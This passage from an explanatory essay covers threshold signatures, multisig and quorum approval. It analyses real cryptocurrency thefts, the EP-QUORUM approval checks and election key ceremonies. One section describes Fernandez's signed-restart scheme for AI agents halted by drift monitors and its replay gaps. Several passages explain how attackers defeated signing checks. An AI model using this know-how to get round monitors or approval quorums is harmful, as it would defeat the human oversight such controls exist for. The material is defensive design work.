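A dishonest member can sabotage this step. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes a flaw in several implementations that let one participant secretly raise the number of shares needed. In the example, the dishonest member would contribute a parabola while the others contributed lines, so two shares would no longer determine the key. The group would think it had a 2-of-3 rule until it tried to sign. The software can prevent this by checking that each member's published commitments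 describe a line.

Members can change their shares without changing the key. Suppose they add a random line that passes through zero, such as 5x. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9, and any two of them still give 7. A thief who stole the treasurer's old share and later steals the chair's new one gets 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11, instead of 7. This protects the group from a thief who collects shares slowly, as long as members delete the old ones. A multisig has no equivalent, because a leaked key remains valid until the contract removes it.

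ECDSA, the signature type that ordinary Ethereum accounts use, is harder to split among members because its formula multiplies secret numbers. Each pair of members has to turn the product of two secrets into a sum without revealing either one. In an example from THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, two members start with 3 and 19, whose product is 57, and end up with numbers such as 40 and 17, which add up to 57. Doing this safely takes extra encryption and several proofs of honest behaviour, each of which programmers can get wrong.

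### Why enough shares do not amount to a review

A valid threshold signature proves that somebody used k shares or the complete key, but not that k people looked at the payment. Members' computers may sign automatically, as they do on exchange networks that process thousands of transactions. Three members may have stored their shares with the same assistant. A thief who has copied the shares can also sign alone, and the signature will look the same as one from an honest meeting.

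Separate signatures have some of these weaknesses too, since a member can sign without reading or let software sign. But they show whose keys signed the payment, so an investigator knows whom to ask. With a threshold signature, a payment made with a stolen key leaves the same evidence as one the members approved. Two thefts in 2026 show how much this matters.

### THORChain: one member in place of twelve

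On 15 May 2026, a thief took about $10.7 million from THORChain. The network divided its funds among five vaults, each controlled by a group of validators using a threshold ECDSA scheme called GG20. A group of 18 needed signatures from 12 members.

According to THORChain, the thief joined the network as a new operator on 13 May and was randomly assigned to one of the vaults. Anyone who paid a deposit could become a validator, and the thief put down about 635,000 RUNE, the network's token. During setup, the thief supplied a malformed encryption key that passed the software's checks, then made the signing process fail 864 times over two and a half days. Each failure leaked a little of the other members' key shares, until the thief had enough to reconstruct the vault's whole key and sign alone.

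THORChain traced the theft to three flaws in a signing library it had taken over from Binance. The library did not properly check members' encryption keys, accepted a proof that was not tied to the number it was supposed to cover, and hid one secret value behind a random number that was too small. Binance had fixed two of these flaws in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain was still using an older version. Its security team had judged that none of the flaws was dangerous alone and had concentrated on replacing GG20. That was a reasonable use of scarce cryptographers, but it left funds dependent on the old code for years.

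With p = 0.05, the capture formula gives a 12-of-18 group about a 3 in a trillion chance of capture. If one corrupt member is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. A larger n then increases the chance, because each new member might be corrupt. In a network that sells membership, even 60% understates the risk, because an attacker could buy a place, and the flaw reduced the number of places needed from twelve to one.

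THORChain's other defences failed to stop the theft. Before signing a payment, honest validators check whether it would leave the vault short of funds, and refuse to sign if it would. This check never ran because the thief no longer needed their signatures. A second check detected the missing money within minutes and had halted trading and signing on six blockchains after about 52 minutes, but the vault was already empty by then. The division of funds into five vaults did limit the loss, because attacking each additional vault would have required another validator with a deposit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

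One validator had caused far more than its share of the failed signings, and THORChain now monitors for this, as other groups should. ChainSecurity (2026) found that an attacker who compromised one signer could recover the full key in several widely used wallets, again by exploiting signing attempts that stop partway. The weak point was often in the code around an audited cryptographic library, so an audit of the library alone would miss it.

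THORChain's reports do not attribute the theft to an AI agent. Its team used advanced AI models to reproduce the attack, but two cryptographers still had to work around the clock, even though they already knew where to look.

### Chainflip: no active member at all

Chainflip, another cryptocurrency exchange network, lost about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. Its vaults had up to 150 validators, and 100 of them had to take part in a signature. The network replaced the shared key every three days.

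The attacker registered a validator account with the minimum deposit and never joined the active group, but registration alone allowed connections to the active validators' computers. Coinzeitung's *Chainflip-Hack traf auch Bitcoin-Tresor*, a summary of Chainflip's first incident report, says Chainflip suspects a flaw in an outside networking library. The flaw apparently let the attacker run code on those computers and read the key shares stored there. Chainflip has not confirmed every step. If its account is right, the attacker used one bug to get the shares from enough of the operators' machines, without breaking any cryptography or corrupting any operator.

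The stolen key produced valid signatures for transfers that Chainflip's system had never requested. Chainflip numbers its withdrawals on Ethereum, and the count had reached about 315,000, but one of these transfers carried a 39-digit number. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) describes an analysis by the data firm Bitquery, which found that this was the only one of 299,677 signatures since 2023 to break the sequence. A rule that accepted only the next number would not have stopped a thief with the key, who could have used that number, but an automatic alarm for out-of-sequence numbers would still be worth having.

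Faster detection might have saved part of the money. The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) reports that the first 122.86 bitcoin left at 1:41 a.m. US Eastern time, about half an hour before the thief emptied the Ethereum vault of $4.86 million. Chainflip's systems registered a warning after that first transfer but did not escalate it automatically.

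Pausing the network did not end the theft either. At 6:24, after the pause, about 10.5 bitcoin moved out of an older vault address. The Block first took this for a rescue by Chainflip, but Chainflip's incident report lists 133.34 bitcoin as stolen, which is almost exactly the sum of this transfer and the first one. Pausing Chainflip's software could not stop someone who could sign for the address directly, and replacing the key did not protect money still at an address the old key controlled.

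THORChain and Chainflip changed their keys every three days, but this did not prevent either loss. THORChain's attacker finished in two and a half days, and Chainflip's attacker drained the Ethereum vault about two and a half days after the last change. Key changes help against thieves who need longer than the interval between changes, so even frequent changes don't protect against a flaw that exposes every share at once. None of the accounts of the Chainflip theft identifies an AI agent as the attacker.

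### Multisigs also run shared code

These cases don't show that multisigs are always safer. According to defiprime's *Liquid Network*, about $320 million left Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin, in September 2026, although nobody had stolen the keys to its multisig. The cause was a bug that made the software confuse entries in its cache, a temporary store of earlier results. Narula (2026) points out in *Liquid hack* that a mathematical proof of the cryptographic code would not have caught the bug, because it was in the system around that code. The forged approvals at Gnosis Pay also came from a software fault, this time in an add-on. Dozens of accounts were drained, by CertiK's count, because they all relied on the same module.

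The private keys in a multisig are mathematically unrelated, so a corrupt member learns nothing about the others' keys by taking part. The contract is also a single public program that outsiders can inspect, and it can impose a spending limit or an execution delay even on a thief who has k keys, unless those keys can change the contract. An account that checks only a threshold signature cannot stop someone who has the complete key.

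THORChain is considering a vault that needs two signatures, each from a different threshold scheme. If each scheme had an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic flaw in a year, the chance of both failing that year would be 1 in 10,000. Deadlock would be more likely, since an outage in either scheme would stop all payments. The two schemes would also have to run on different machines, or an attacker could collect both sets of shares in a break-in like the one Chainflip suspects.

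### Separating the threshold from the signature

Porechna argues that a threshold signature combines two jobs that a group could do separately. The first is identifying who approved, and the second, the only one that needs a threshold, is establishing that enough members did.

In Porechna's design, each member signs the action with an ordinary key. The members also jointly compute a number called a seal. For each action they hold Shamir shares of two secret numbers, a and b, which they use once. Software converts the details of the action into a number x, and the seal is

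seal = a × x + b.

Each member calculates their own share of the seal, and any k shares determine it. The executor checks the signatures, compares the shares with commitments it stored during setup, and acts only if both the signatures and the seal are valid. Someone who steals k signing keys could empty a multisig but could not produce the seal without the members' secret shares.

The second barrier fails if a thief holds the signing keys of k members who have already approved an action that is still pending. Each approval reveals that member's shares of a and b for that action, and the thief can use the revealed shares to approve a different one. The group therefore has to freeze pending actions as soon as it discovers a stolen key. The barrier also adds little protection if members keep their signing keys and shares on the same computer. Like any k-of-n rule, the design fails if k members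 take bribes or act under threat.

Porechna's design is mainly meant to make signatures easier to replace. A large quantum computer could break both ECDSA and Schnorr signatures, and a US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to move to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. One of the standard replacements, SLH-DSA, is very hard to turn into an efficient threshold scheme. A group that uses ordinary signatures, in a multisig or in Porechna's design, can replace its members' keys one at a time, whereas a group that uses threshold signatures also has to replace its shares and signing protocol.

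Porechna's second paper compares six families of designs on three properties: whether they produce one ordinary signature, whether they prevent anyone from signing alone, and whether the group can change the type of signature without rebuilding its threshold system. None of the six has all three, although Porechna does not claim that such a design is impossible. The seal is still at an early stage. Its public code is a demonstration, and some details of refreshing the shares are unresolved.

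### FROST and the work at NIST

FROST is the best-documented way to produce threshold Schnorr signatures. It follows the method in the example above and adds protection against members who cheat or open many signing sessions at once. Members exchange messages in two rounds to produce a signature that ordinary software accepts. Connolly, Komlo, Goldberg and Wood published its specification, RFC 9591, in 2024. FROST avoids the multiplication of secrets that made THORChain's scheme complicated, but it does not protect shares on a hacked computer. Chainflip's software implemented FROST when Trail of Bits reviewed it in 2023.

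The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards many governments and companies follow, issued its final call for threshold schemes in January 2026 and is still collecting proposals. Teams first submit a short preview and later a full package with a specification, open-source code and test results. By 20 November, NIST had listed 60 previews from three rounds but had not yet set deadlines for the full packages. The previews include FROST, several threshold versions of ECDSA and of the quantum-resistant ML-DSA, and DKLs, the type of scheme that THORChain plans to adopt.

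The call may not lead directly to a standard. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) sets out a period of public analysis, followed by a report on the submissions that may recommend further steps. For now, a buyer who wants a threshold signature has to judge the implementation by who has audited it, whether the audit covered the networking and key storage, and how quickly the supplier adopts security fixes. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* introduces a public catalogue of recurring mistakes that the security firm helped launch after the THORChain theft. The catalogue would be a sensible starting point for an audit.

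### Matching the mechanism to the agent

An agent that manages a treasury on Ethereum or a similar blockchain should usually send its requests to a multisig contract. Outsiders can see which keys approved each payment, and the group can replace a member without moving its money. The contract can also give the agent an allowance. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest #9* describes an account that requires three of five signers for most spending, under a daily cap, but lets a single key make small transfers for a limited time. An agent could hold that key.

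Threshold signatures make more sense for an agent that uses accounts accepting only one signature, or many blockchains with different rules. FROST is the simpler choice wherever the destination accepts Schnorr signatures. The group should divide its money between several keys, stop retrying after a few failed signings by the same member, and have each member's software check the payment before contributing to the signature.

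When an agent pays bills through a bank, edits a membership list or publishes documents, there is usually no smart contract to count approvals, and the receiving system would not recognise a threshold signature. Signed approvals with an executor are the practical option. The agent must have no access to the executor's credential or settings. The cooperative's bank runs the executor, which adds little new risk because the cooperative already trusts the bank with its money. Running the executor on the same server as the agent would add a great deal of risk.

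An agent that is a member should have an ordinary signing key if possible. An attacker who takes over an agent in a multisig gains one signature. In a threshold scheme, the agent exchanges secret calculations with every other member, so an attacker who takes it over is in the same position as the thief who extracted THORChain's whole key.

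## Making each approval cover one exact action

An executor can count signatures correctly and still do something that nobody approved. Suppose three of the cooperative's five members approve the roofer's €40,000 payment, and a thief changes the account number before the bank's software acts. The payment still has its three approvals, so the software sends the money to the thief. Software can prevent this by tying every approval to the exact details of one action, but members can still approve details they don't understand. Attackers have stolen billions of dollars by getting valid signatures on transactions that nobody meant to authorise.

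### From request to payment

EP-QUORUM, Schrock's draft specification, describes the process step by step. It is one company's individual draft, not an IETF standard, but its list of checks is useful to anyone designing such a system.

When the agent proposes the payment, software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the payment's exact details. Changing one digit of the account number gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different payments with the same hash.

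Each member then receives a separate, one-time request to sign a form containing the payment's hash, a hash of the rule that governs the payment, and the member's identity. The member unlocks a personal device, for instance with a fingerprint, and the device signs the form. Coordinating software checks each approval as it arrives and rejects any that are invalid. The executor later repeats the checks on the whole set, because the coordinating software may be faulty or malicious.

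| What the executor checks | What could go wrong without the check |
|---|---|
| The rule is complete and readable | A blank rule lets every payment through |
| Every signature is valid | A thief forges an approval |
| Every approval contains this payment's hash | Approvals for one invoice pay another |
| Every signer is on the list for this action, in the stated role | A resident who may approve garden supplies approves a new roof |
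| The signers are different people, and none of them made the request | The treasurer requests a payment and then approves it |
| The signers' keys are different | One phone enrolled under two names counts twice |
| There are at least k approvals | Two people spend money that needs three |
| The approvals follow the listed order, if the rule sets one | The chair's approval takes the accountant's place |
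| Each approval depends on the one before it, if the rule requires this | The chair signs before the accountant has approved anything |
| All the approvals fall within a time window | A thief adds a stolen third approval to two that are months old |

The executor refuses the payment if any check fails or if it encounters something it does not recognise. It refuses even if only one signature is invalid and three others are valid. A hostile coordinator could exploit this to block payments, but it could already block them by discarding approvals.

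The executor also needs its own trusted copy of the rule and the members' keys. If it relied on the rule that came with the approvals, a thief could attach a 1-of-1 rule naming the thief as the only member, and every check would pass. Each approval contains the rule's hash, so when the group changes the rule, approvals collected under the old one stop counting.

After making the payment, the executor marks the approvals as used so that no one can use them to pay the roofer again. This works only if every executor checks the same record of used approvals. An auditor who later receives copies of the approvals can confirm who signed what, but can't tell from them whether a member's key is still valid.

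A hash protects only the details that go into it. If the request reads "pay invoice 117 to the roofer" and the executor looks up the account number in a list of suppliers, an agent that can edit the list can redirect the payment after the members have approved it, without changing the hash. The request should therefore contain the account number, the amount, the currency and the account to debit. Similarly, members should approve one exact version of a software update instead of "the latest".

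The time window in EP-QUORUM is 15 minutes by default, measured from the first approval. It limits how long a thief who already has two approvals can spend obtaining a third. But if members sign whenever they see a request, with the six-hour average response time used earlier, a 3-of-5 group would get its third approval within 15 minutes of the first only 0.9% of the time. Members can solve this by circulating the exact request and its hash in advance, taking as long as they need to check it, and then signing together on a call.

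### Approvals that only looked sequential

The order of approvals sometimes matters. The cooperative might want the accountant to check an invoice before the chair approves it. Earlier revisions of EP-QUORUM tried to prove the order by putting a hash of each member's form into the next member's form. This failed because the hash covered the form without its signature, and software can fill in all the forms before anyone signs. The chair could sign before the accountant, and the approvals would still appear to be in the right order.

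The revision of September 2026 repairs this by hashing the completed approval. If S is the accountant's approval, including the signature, then the chair's form has to contain

link(S) = SHA-256(D ‖ S),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, D is a fixed label for this use, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Nobody can predict the accountant's signature, so nobody can compute the link until the accountant has signed. If the accountant signs the same form again and the signature differs, the link breaks and the chair has to sign again too. Groups cannot convert old approvals by relabelling them and have to collect new ones.

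If the hash function and signatures are sound, the link proves that the chair approved after the accountant did. It does not prove that the chair read the accountant's approval, or when either of them signed, because the times on the forms are unverified. Schrock offers no formal proof of the new design, and its test programs all come from one team.

Ordering also makes deadlock much more likely. In an ordered k-of-n rule under EP-QUORUM, the first k people on the list must all sign, and no one else can replace them, so an ordered 3-of-5 rule is in effect a 3-of-3 rule. With the earlier values of p = 0.05 and q = 0.10, ordering raises the chance of deadlock from 0.86% to 27.1% and lowers the chance of capture from 0.12% to 0.0125%.

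The cooperative could get the order it wants with less risk of deadlock if the accountant signed a report on the invoice and the software included that report in the payment request before hashing it. Every approval of the request would then have to come after the report. If any two of the other four members could complete the quorum, only the accountant would be indispensable, and the chance of deadlock would be about 10%.

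### Restarting a halted agent

Fernandez applies similar checks to the decision to restart an AI agent. Monitoring software estimates how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from an approved baseline and halts the agent when the drift is too great. The agent may recover automatically if the drift soon falls, but restarting requires a signed human decision, which Fernandez calls an Accountability Proof Block, if the drift stays high.

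The block has three parts. The first is the evidence, which includes the drift estimate, the time, the cause of the halt, a unique event number, and hashes of the baseline and of the agent's log. The second is the decision, including its scope, the reason for it, and the name of the person who made it. The third is that person's signature over both. The agent's software cannot forge a decision without the person's key, and if the person changes the evidence, the signature becomes invalid. In the k-of-n version, each member signs the same evidence and the same decision.

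Fernandez tested the k-of-n version in seven scenarios of 1,000 events each.

| Signatures supplied | Signatures required | Result in all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| One valid | 1 | Accepted |
| Two valid | 2 | Accepted |
| Three valid | 3 | Accepted |
| One valid | 2 | Rejected |
| Two valid | 3 | Rejected |
| One valid and one forged | 2 | Rejected |
| One person's, counted twice | 2 | Rejected |

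Another experiment tested replay, the reuse of a valid approval. Fernandez submitted the same block 1,000 times to a verifier that rejected blocks more than 300 seconds old. The verifier accepted all 1,000 submissions, although it should have accepted only the first. When it also recorded each event number it had accepted, it accepted the first submission and rejected the other 999. An executor needs both checks because an age limit prevents late use but not repeated use.

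Fernandez's design leaves two gaps. The verifier keeps its list of used event numbers only for the current session, so if it lost the list when restarting, it would accept recent blocks again. Designers should store the list permanently. The k-of-n definition includes the event-number check but omits the age limit, so a block that k members signed and nobody submitted could remain usable long afterwards.

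These experiments show that the verifier worked as coded. They give little evidence of how well people would use it, because software held the signing keys and a programmed rule made the decisions. In one experiment, that rule restarted the agent after all 1,800 halts that needed a decision. When Fernandez lowered the rule's two cut-offs, the same number of halts led to 1,037 restarts, 727 refusals and 36 changes to the baseline. The blocks were valid in both cases, because the verifier checks who signed and cannot judge whether a restart is wise. A deceived member or k colluding members would also produce a valid block.

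Fernandez replaced a member's key on the register with an unrelated key, and the verifier rejected all 1,000 of that member's genuine signatures. A real attack would be harder to stop, because a thief would be more likely to register a key of their own and sign with it, and the verifier would accept that signature. The register therefore needs as much protection as the threshold itself, and Fernandez does require a signed block for any change to it.

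### Bybit and Drift: genuine signatures on the wrong transaction

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. This was a record until the Binance theft, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The money was in a cold wallet that needed several people's signatures. The signers' screens showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed changed the program that controlled the wallet.

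Almost all of EP-QUORUM's checks would have passed, because the signers were different people with different keys and all signed the same transaction. A higher threshold would have helped only if one of the extra signers had used a display the attackers had not altered.

Classifying actions by their actual contents would have been more useful. An executor that detected a change to the wallet's program could require the extra signatures and delay appropriate for a rule change, even if every screen described the transaction as a payment. An AI agent that writes the requests should not also classify them.

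The theft from the trading platform Drift on 1 April 2026 also relied on genuine signatures. Any two of the five members of its security council could hand over control of the platform, with no delay before execution. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), by the security firm BlockSec, puts the loss at about $285.3 million and finds that nobody had stolen the members' keys. Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* quotes Drift's timeline, which describes several weeks of preparation. Drift believed the attacker had probably tricked members into approving the transactions in advance.

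Transactions on Solana, the blockchain that Drift uses, normally expire after about two minutes, according to Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces*. People who keep their keys on offline devices may need longer to sign, so Solana also offers durable nonces, which let a signed transaction stay valid indefinitely. Each such transaction still works only once. Unlike the blocks in Fernandez's replay test, Drift's approvals therefore could not be reused, but they did not expire.

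By 23 March the attacker had apparently obtained two members' signatures. Drift replaced a council member on 27 March, which made those signatures useless, but by 30 March the attacker seems to have had two new ones. On 1 April the attacker submitted two transactions in quick succession. The first created and approved a proposal to transfer control, and the second added the other approval and carried out the transfer. The proposal was not on the blockchain before the first transaction, so the other members had had nothing to inspect or cancel. The attacker then made the platform accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans, inflated its price, loosened the withdrawal limits and took real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

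An expiry time would have made this theft harder, because the signatures were probably about two days old when the attacker used them. EP-QUORUM's 15-minute window might not have prevented it, because the window limits only the gap between approvals, and the attacker could have deceived both members within that time. The executor also has to check the approvals' age against a trusted clock when it acts, which Schrock leaves to a separate rule. Even then, an attacker who collected two signatures quickly could use them immediately.

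A threshold of three would also have forced the attacker to deceive another member. A ban on approving one's own proposal might have had the same effect, if one member's signature both created and approved the transfer. A delay would have given the council time to see the proposal and cancel it.

The change of members cancelled the first set of signatures, which is a good reason to tie approvals to the current membership, as EP-QUORUM does through the rule's hash. But BlockSec suggests that the change may also have helped the attacker, because members expect administrative signing requests during a handover and are more likely to approve them. A group can reduce this danger by listing in advance the exact transactions a handover needs and signing nothing else until the handover is over.

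Brooks (2026) reports in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* that Drift has stopped its signers from using durable nonces, and that Drift's users have $295 million in outstanding losses. A draft change to Solana would remove the feature, but not before 5 May 2027 (EconoTimes, *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027*, 2026). Organisations that sign offline would have to adapt. A group with offline keys can set an expiry time for approvals, but it should be long enough for the slowest necessary signer, perhaps a day. Any member should be able to withdraw an approval before it expires.

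No AI agent is known to have taken part in either theft.

### Binance: signatures without a review

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. They had gained access to the service that signs the exchange's transactions and used it to sign their own. Binance found no evidence that its private keys had leaked, according to Keystone Law's *The Binance Hack* (2026).

iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* and The Block summarise Binance's initial report. In June, an engineer on the team that runs its wallets installed a tampered program while trying to set up an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, another employee attended fake job interviews and downloaded an "assignment" that contained malicious code. On 20 October,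 the attackers used that person's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. Nine days later, they used one engineer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run the script that began the theft.

Human attackers worked through the AI tool, and none of these accounts describes an AI agent that decided to steal. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. The accounts do not explain exactly what the tool could do, but its role should worry any group whose members work for one company. If the two engineers had belonged to a 2-of-3 group and kept their signing keys on those computers, the attackers could have reached a quorum through one tool. Members should keep their keys on devices that no shared AI tool can control.

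Binding approvals to exact actions would have helped only if the component holding the keys had checked those approvals. None of these accounts mentions a group that had to approve the transfers, and a busy exchange could not ask people to sign every customer's withdrawal. But its key-holding hardware could sign small withdrawals automatically until they reach a cumulative limit, then require k approvals for any more. Five Binance wallets sent the attackers 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes, and a limit might have stopped most of that. The attackers might have been able to change the limit if it had been a setting in the signing service.

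The attackers also used the signing service to give their own program some rights over one of Binance's Ethereum wallets, according to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, another summary of the report. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the program could keep moving money because it did not depend on the withdrawal system. Staff had to devise a way to revoke the program's rights during the theft. The last unauthorised transfer went through nearly four hours after the first. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

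A single-use check offers little protection when the approved action grants a standing permission, because that permission can allow any number of transfers. An executor should treat a request for a standing permission as a rule change, with a higher threshold and an expiry date. Before granting the permission, the group should also prepare the transaction that revokes it and practise using it. Allowances for AI agents need the same precautions, since suspending an agent may not cancel the permissions it has already given to other programs.

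### Helping members notice a bad request

The evidence on human reviewers is discouraging but incomplete. In the study of permission rules, users had approved most of the overreaching actions that went through, and the code reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study became more approving with experience. Neither study measured how many bad requests a k-of-n group would miss.

The display members see may matter more than the number of signatures required. Suppose a misleading display fools each member of a five-person group nine times out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, a 3-of-5 rule lets through 99% of bad requests, and a 4-of-5 rule still lets through 92%. If a better display reduces each member's mistakes to one in ten, the 3-of-5 rule lets through only 0.86%. Members who share a display will not make independent mistakes, so a fourth signature would help even less in practice.

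A good summary states what will change, in words the members use. For the roofer it might read: "Pay €40,000 from the repairs account to the account ending 4471. This supplier's account number changed yesterday." Software should build this text directly from the details it hashes, using a fixed template, because if the agent writes the summary, a manipulated agent can describe a theft as a repair. The agent can still add an explanation, as long as the screen separates it from the facts.

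At least one member should read the request on a device that uses different software and a different connection. That device should decode the transaction, compute its hash independently, and compare the whole hash with the one awaiting signature. People who compare hashes by eye tend to look at only the first few characters, so an attacker can keep changing an unimportant detail of a malicious transaction, such as a reference number, until those characters match. Matching eight characters takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make within an hour.

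An independent display still cannot show that the invoice itself is false. To find that out, a member has to check a source outside the request, for example by calling the roofer on the phone number in the original contract. The software could also ask one member to type in the account number from that contract before signing, which would expose a changed account number.

Checks this careful are practical only for a few requests. In Fernandez's simulation, the agent halted so often that it needed 1,800 signed decisions in 10,000 steps, about one every six steps. The simulation deliberately made the agent drift, so a real system should halt less often. If a real agent did halt nearly that often, members would stop reading the evidence, and the organisation should fix the agent or reduce its powers instead of asking them to approve each restart.

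Schrock recommends recording when each member received a request, first opened it and signed it. The executor could then flag an approval that came too quickly, such as one signed four seconds after the member opened a ten-page contract. A short review time is good evidence of carelessness, but a member can also open a request and leave it unread, so a long review time is only weak evidence of care. The times come from the coordinating software, which could report them falsely, so Schrock suggests that the software's operator sign the record.

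Refusal rates are useful only when there are many requests. Suppose 2% of requests are bad and a careful member refuses nine out of ten of them, or 1.8% of all requests. This member would have only a 2.6% chance of approving 200 in a row, so a run that long would be suspicious. But the cooperative makes just five large payments a year, and a careful member has a 91% chance of approving them all. Schrock wants quorums only for rare actions, so most of these groups will learn almost nothing about any one member from the refusal rate.

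Planted errors are a better test for small groups. The coordinator sends a realistic bad request, such as an invoice with a changed account number, and the executor blocks it whatever the members decide. But measuring a low miss rate takes many tests. At the 95% confidence level, a member who catches 20 out of 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14% of them in the long run. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 catches in a row.

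The cooperative could not run that many tests without overwhelming its members, but a few each year could expose a serious weakness. If three of the five members approve the same false invoice, the group learns that it would have paid the invoice under its 3-of-5 rule. Before a real thief sends one, the members can check whether they all relied on the same summary and change what they are shown.

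## Applying the rule in elections

An election office has several separate powers, and a corrupt official or a faulty agent could do different harm with each.

| Power | Harm from misuse | Can officials repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the voter roll | Eligible people can't vote, or ineligible people can | Yes, if voters find out in time |
| Preparing ballots | A candidate's name is missing | Yes, before voting starts |
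| Judging disputed ballots | Officials reject valid votes or accept invalid ones | Yes, if they keep the ballots |
| Decrypting totals | Somebody learns how individuals voted | No |
| Certifying the result | The wrong candidate takes office | Sometimes, through a recount or a court |

Decryption needs the strongest protection against capture because nobody can make votes secret again once they are revealed. Certification often has a legal deadline, so deadlock is a serious danger there too. Where possible, different people should hold each power. If the same three people could remove voters, reject ballots and certify the result, an attacker who captured that group could steal the election.

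### What AI does in election offices

Most official uses of AI involve nothing like these powers. The case studies in *AI in Action* (2026), a guide for election offices from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, cover social media posts, poll-worker schedules, turnout forecasts, meeting minutes and training materials. Even these uses need checking. One AI transcript contained inappropriate words that nobody had spoken. The Commission wants staff to review every output and advises offices not to start with legal determinations or mission-critical processes. It also tells them never to enter an individual's voter registration information into an AI tool.

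Few US election offices use AI. In early 2026, 16% of local election officials said they used it in their work, twice the share in 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). They mostly used it for routine tasks such as drafting press releases. The slides in the Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026) show that AI vendors had approached 19% of officials. Only 834 of the 8,760 officials invited answered, so the true figures could be somewhat different. Declare News reports that the organiser of a series of US training clinics on AI and elections knew of nobody suggesting that AI should count votes.

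There is no public record of an election authority giving an AI agent any of the five powers. India has come closest, during a re-registration of voters called the Special Intensive Revision. In West Bengal, software compared voters' documents with older rolls and flagged "logical discrepancies". The Straits Times' *India voter register deletions spark outrage* (2026) describes the software as AI-based and lists its triggers, including a name spelled differently in 2002 and 2025, more than six voters linked to one ancestor, and an age gap of less than 15 or more than 45 years between a voter and a parent. The software flagged 13.1 million voters, or 17% of the state's total, according to The Reporters' Collective's *ECI's software branded 3.66 crore voters as suspects*.

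Training slides from the Chief Electoral Officer, West Bengal assign the decision on each notice to human registration officers. But *ECI misled the SC on SIR in West Bengal*, an investigation by the Indian journalists' group The Reporters' Collective, found that each officer had to sign tens of thousands of notices within two weeks and did so perfunctorily. An officer who signed 20,000 notices in 14 ten-hour days would have had about 25 seconds for each. The investigation also found that computers had translated most of the 2002 records from Bangla into English, which could easily have produced false spelling differences.

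India's Supreme Court proposed that judicial officers decide the disputed cases instead, citing a "trust deficit" between the state government and the Election Commission (Supreme Court Observer, *SC turns to Calcutta HC for adjudication of LD claims*). The Commission later told the court that these officers had rejected 47% of the cases (Roy, 2026, *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*). If a rejection means that the voter lost, more than half of the flags that reached a judicial officer were wrong. The software was not an agent with authority to delete anyone, but the officers' signatures did little to limit its effect.

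### Three ways to hold the key to a secret vote

Some electronic voting systems publish every ballot in encrypted form, so that anyone can check the count without learning how anybody voted. But whoever holds the decryption key could use it to read individual ballots. *REACTIVE* (2024) compares three arrangements for holding this key. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, who wrote the paper, all work on ElectionGuard, one of the systems it assesses.

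| Arrangement | Keys needed to read votes | Lost keys that stop the count |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 1 |
| A key that needs every trustee | n | 1 |
| A threshold key | k | n−k+1 |

A single key is the simplest to create, but a thief who gets it can read every vote. Backups protect against loss but give a thief more places to look. Requiring every trustee's key makes theft much harder, but losing any one key stops the count. The key-generation software for this scheme can be a dozen lines of Python, short enough for a knowledgeable trustee to review on the spot.

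A threshold key still works if some shares are lost, but the trustees have to exchange secret shares over several rounds, and even an expert may struggle to review the code during a key ceremony. Small groups can use a simpler method. Three trustees sitting around a table can each create a key and give a copy to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys, so the group has a 2-of-3 rule without threshold software.

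### Making a key together

Suppose the cooperative votes online on a new rule. The treasurer, the chair and the accountant are the trustees, and all three of their keys are needed. The software computes powers of 2 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. These remainders repeat each time the exponent grows by 11, so arithmetic on the secret exponents is modulo 11, as it was for the shares in the earlier example of Shamir's scheme.

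The treasurer picks the secret 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. The chair picks 5 and publishes 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. The accountant picks 10 and publishes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves 12. Anyone can multiply the three published numbers to get the election's public key:

8 × 9 × 12 = 864 = 13 (modulo 23).

The matching secret key is 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 = 7 (modulo 11), and 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 13. Nobody has ever computed this key, though with numbers this small an outsider could find it by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret key from the public key.

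A voter's software encrypts a vote v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, by choosing a random number r and publishing the pair

(2ʳ, 2ᵛ × 13ʳ).

If three people vote yes, no and yes, with random numbers 2, 3 and 4, their encrypted ballots are (4, 16), (8, 12) and (16, 13). Multiplying the first numbers modulo 23 gives 6, and multiplying the second numbers modulo 23 gives 12. The pair (6, 12) is an encryption of the total.

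To decrypt the total, each trustee raises 6 to the power of their own secret key. The results are 9, 2 and 4, and their product is 72, which leaves a remainder of 3. Dividing 12 by 3 gives 4, or 2², so there were two yes votes. The trustees have decrypted the total without decrypting any single ballot or revealing their keys.

### How a dishonest trustee can control the key

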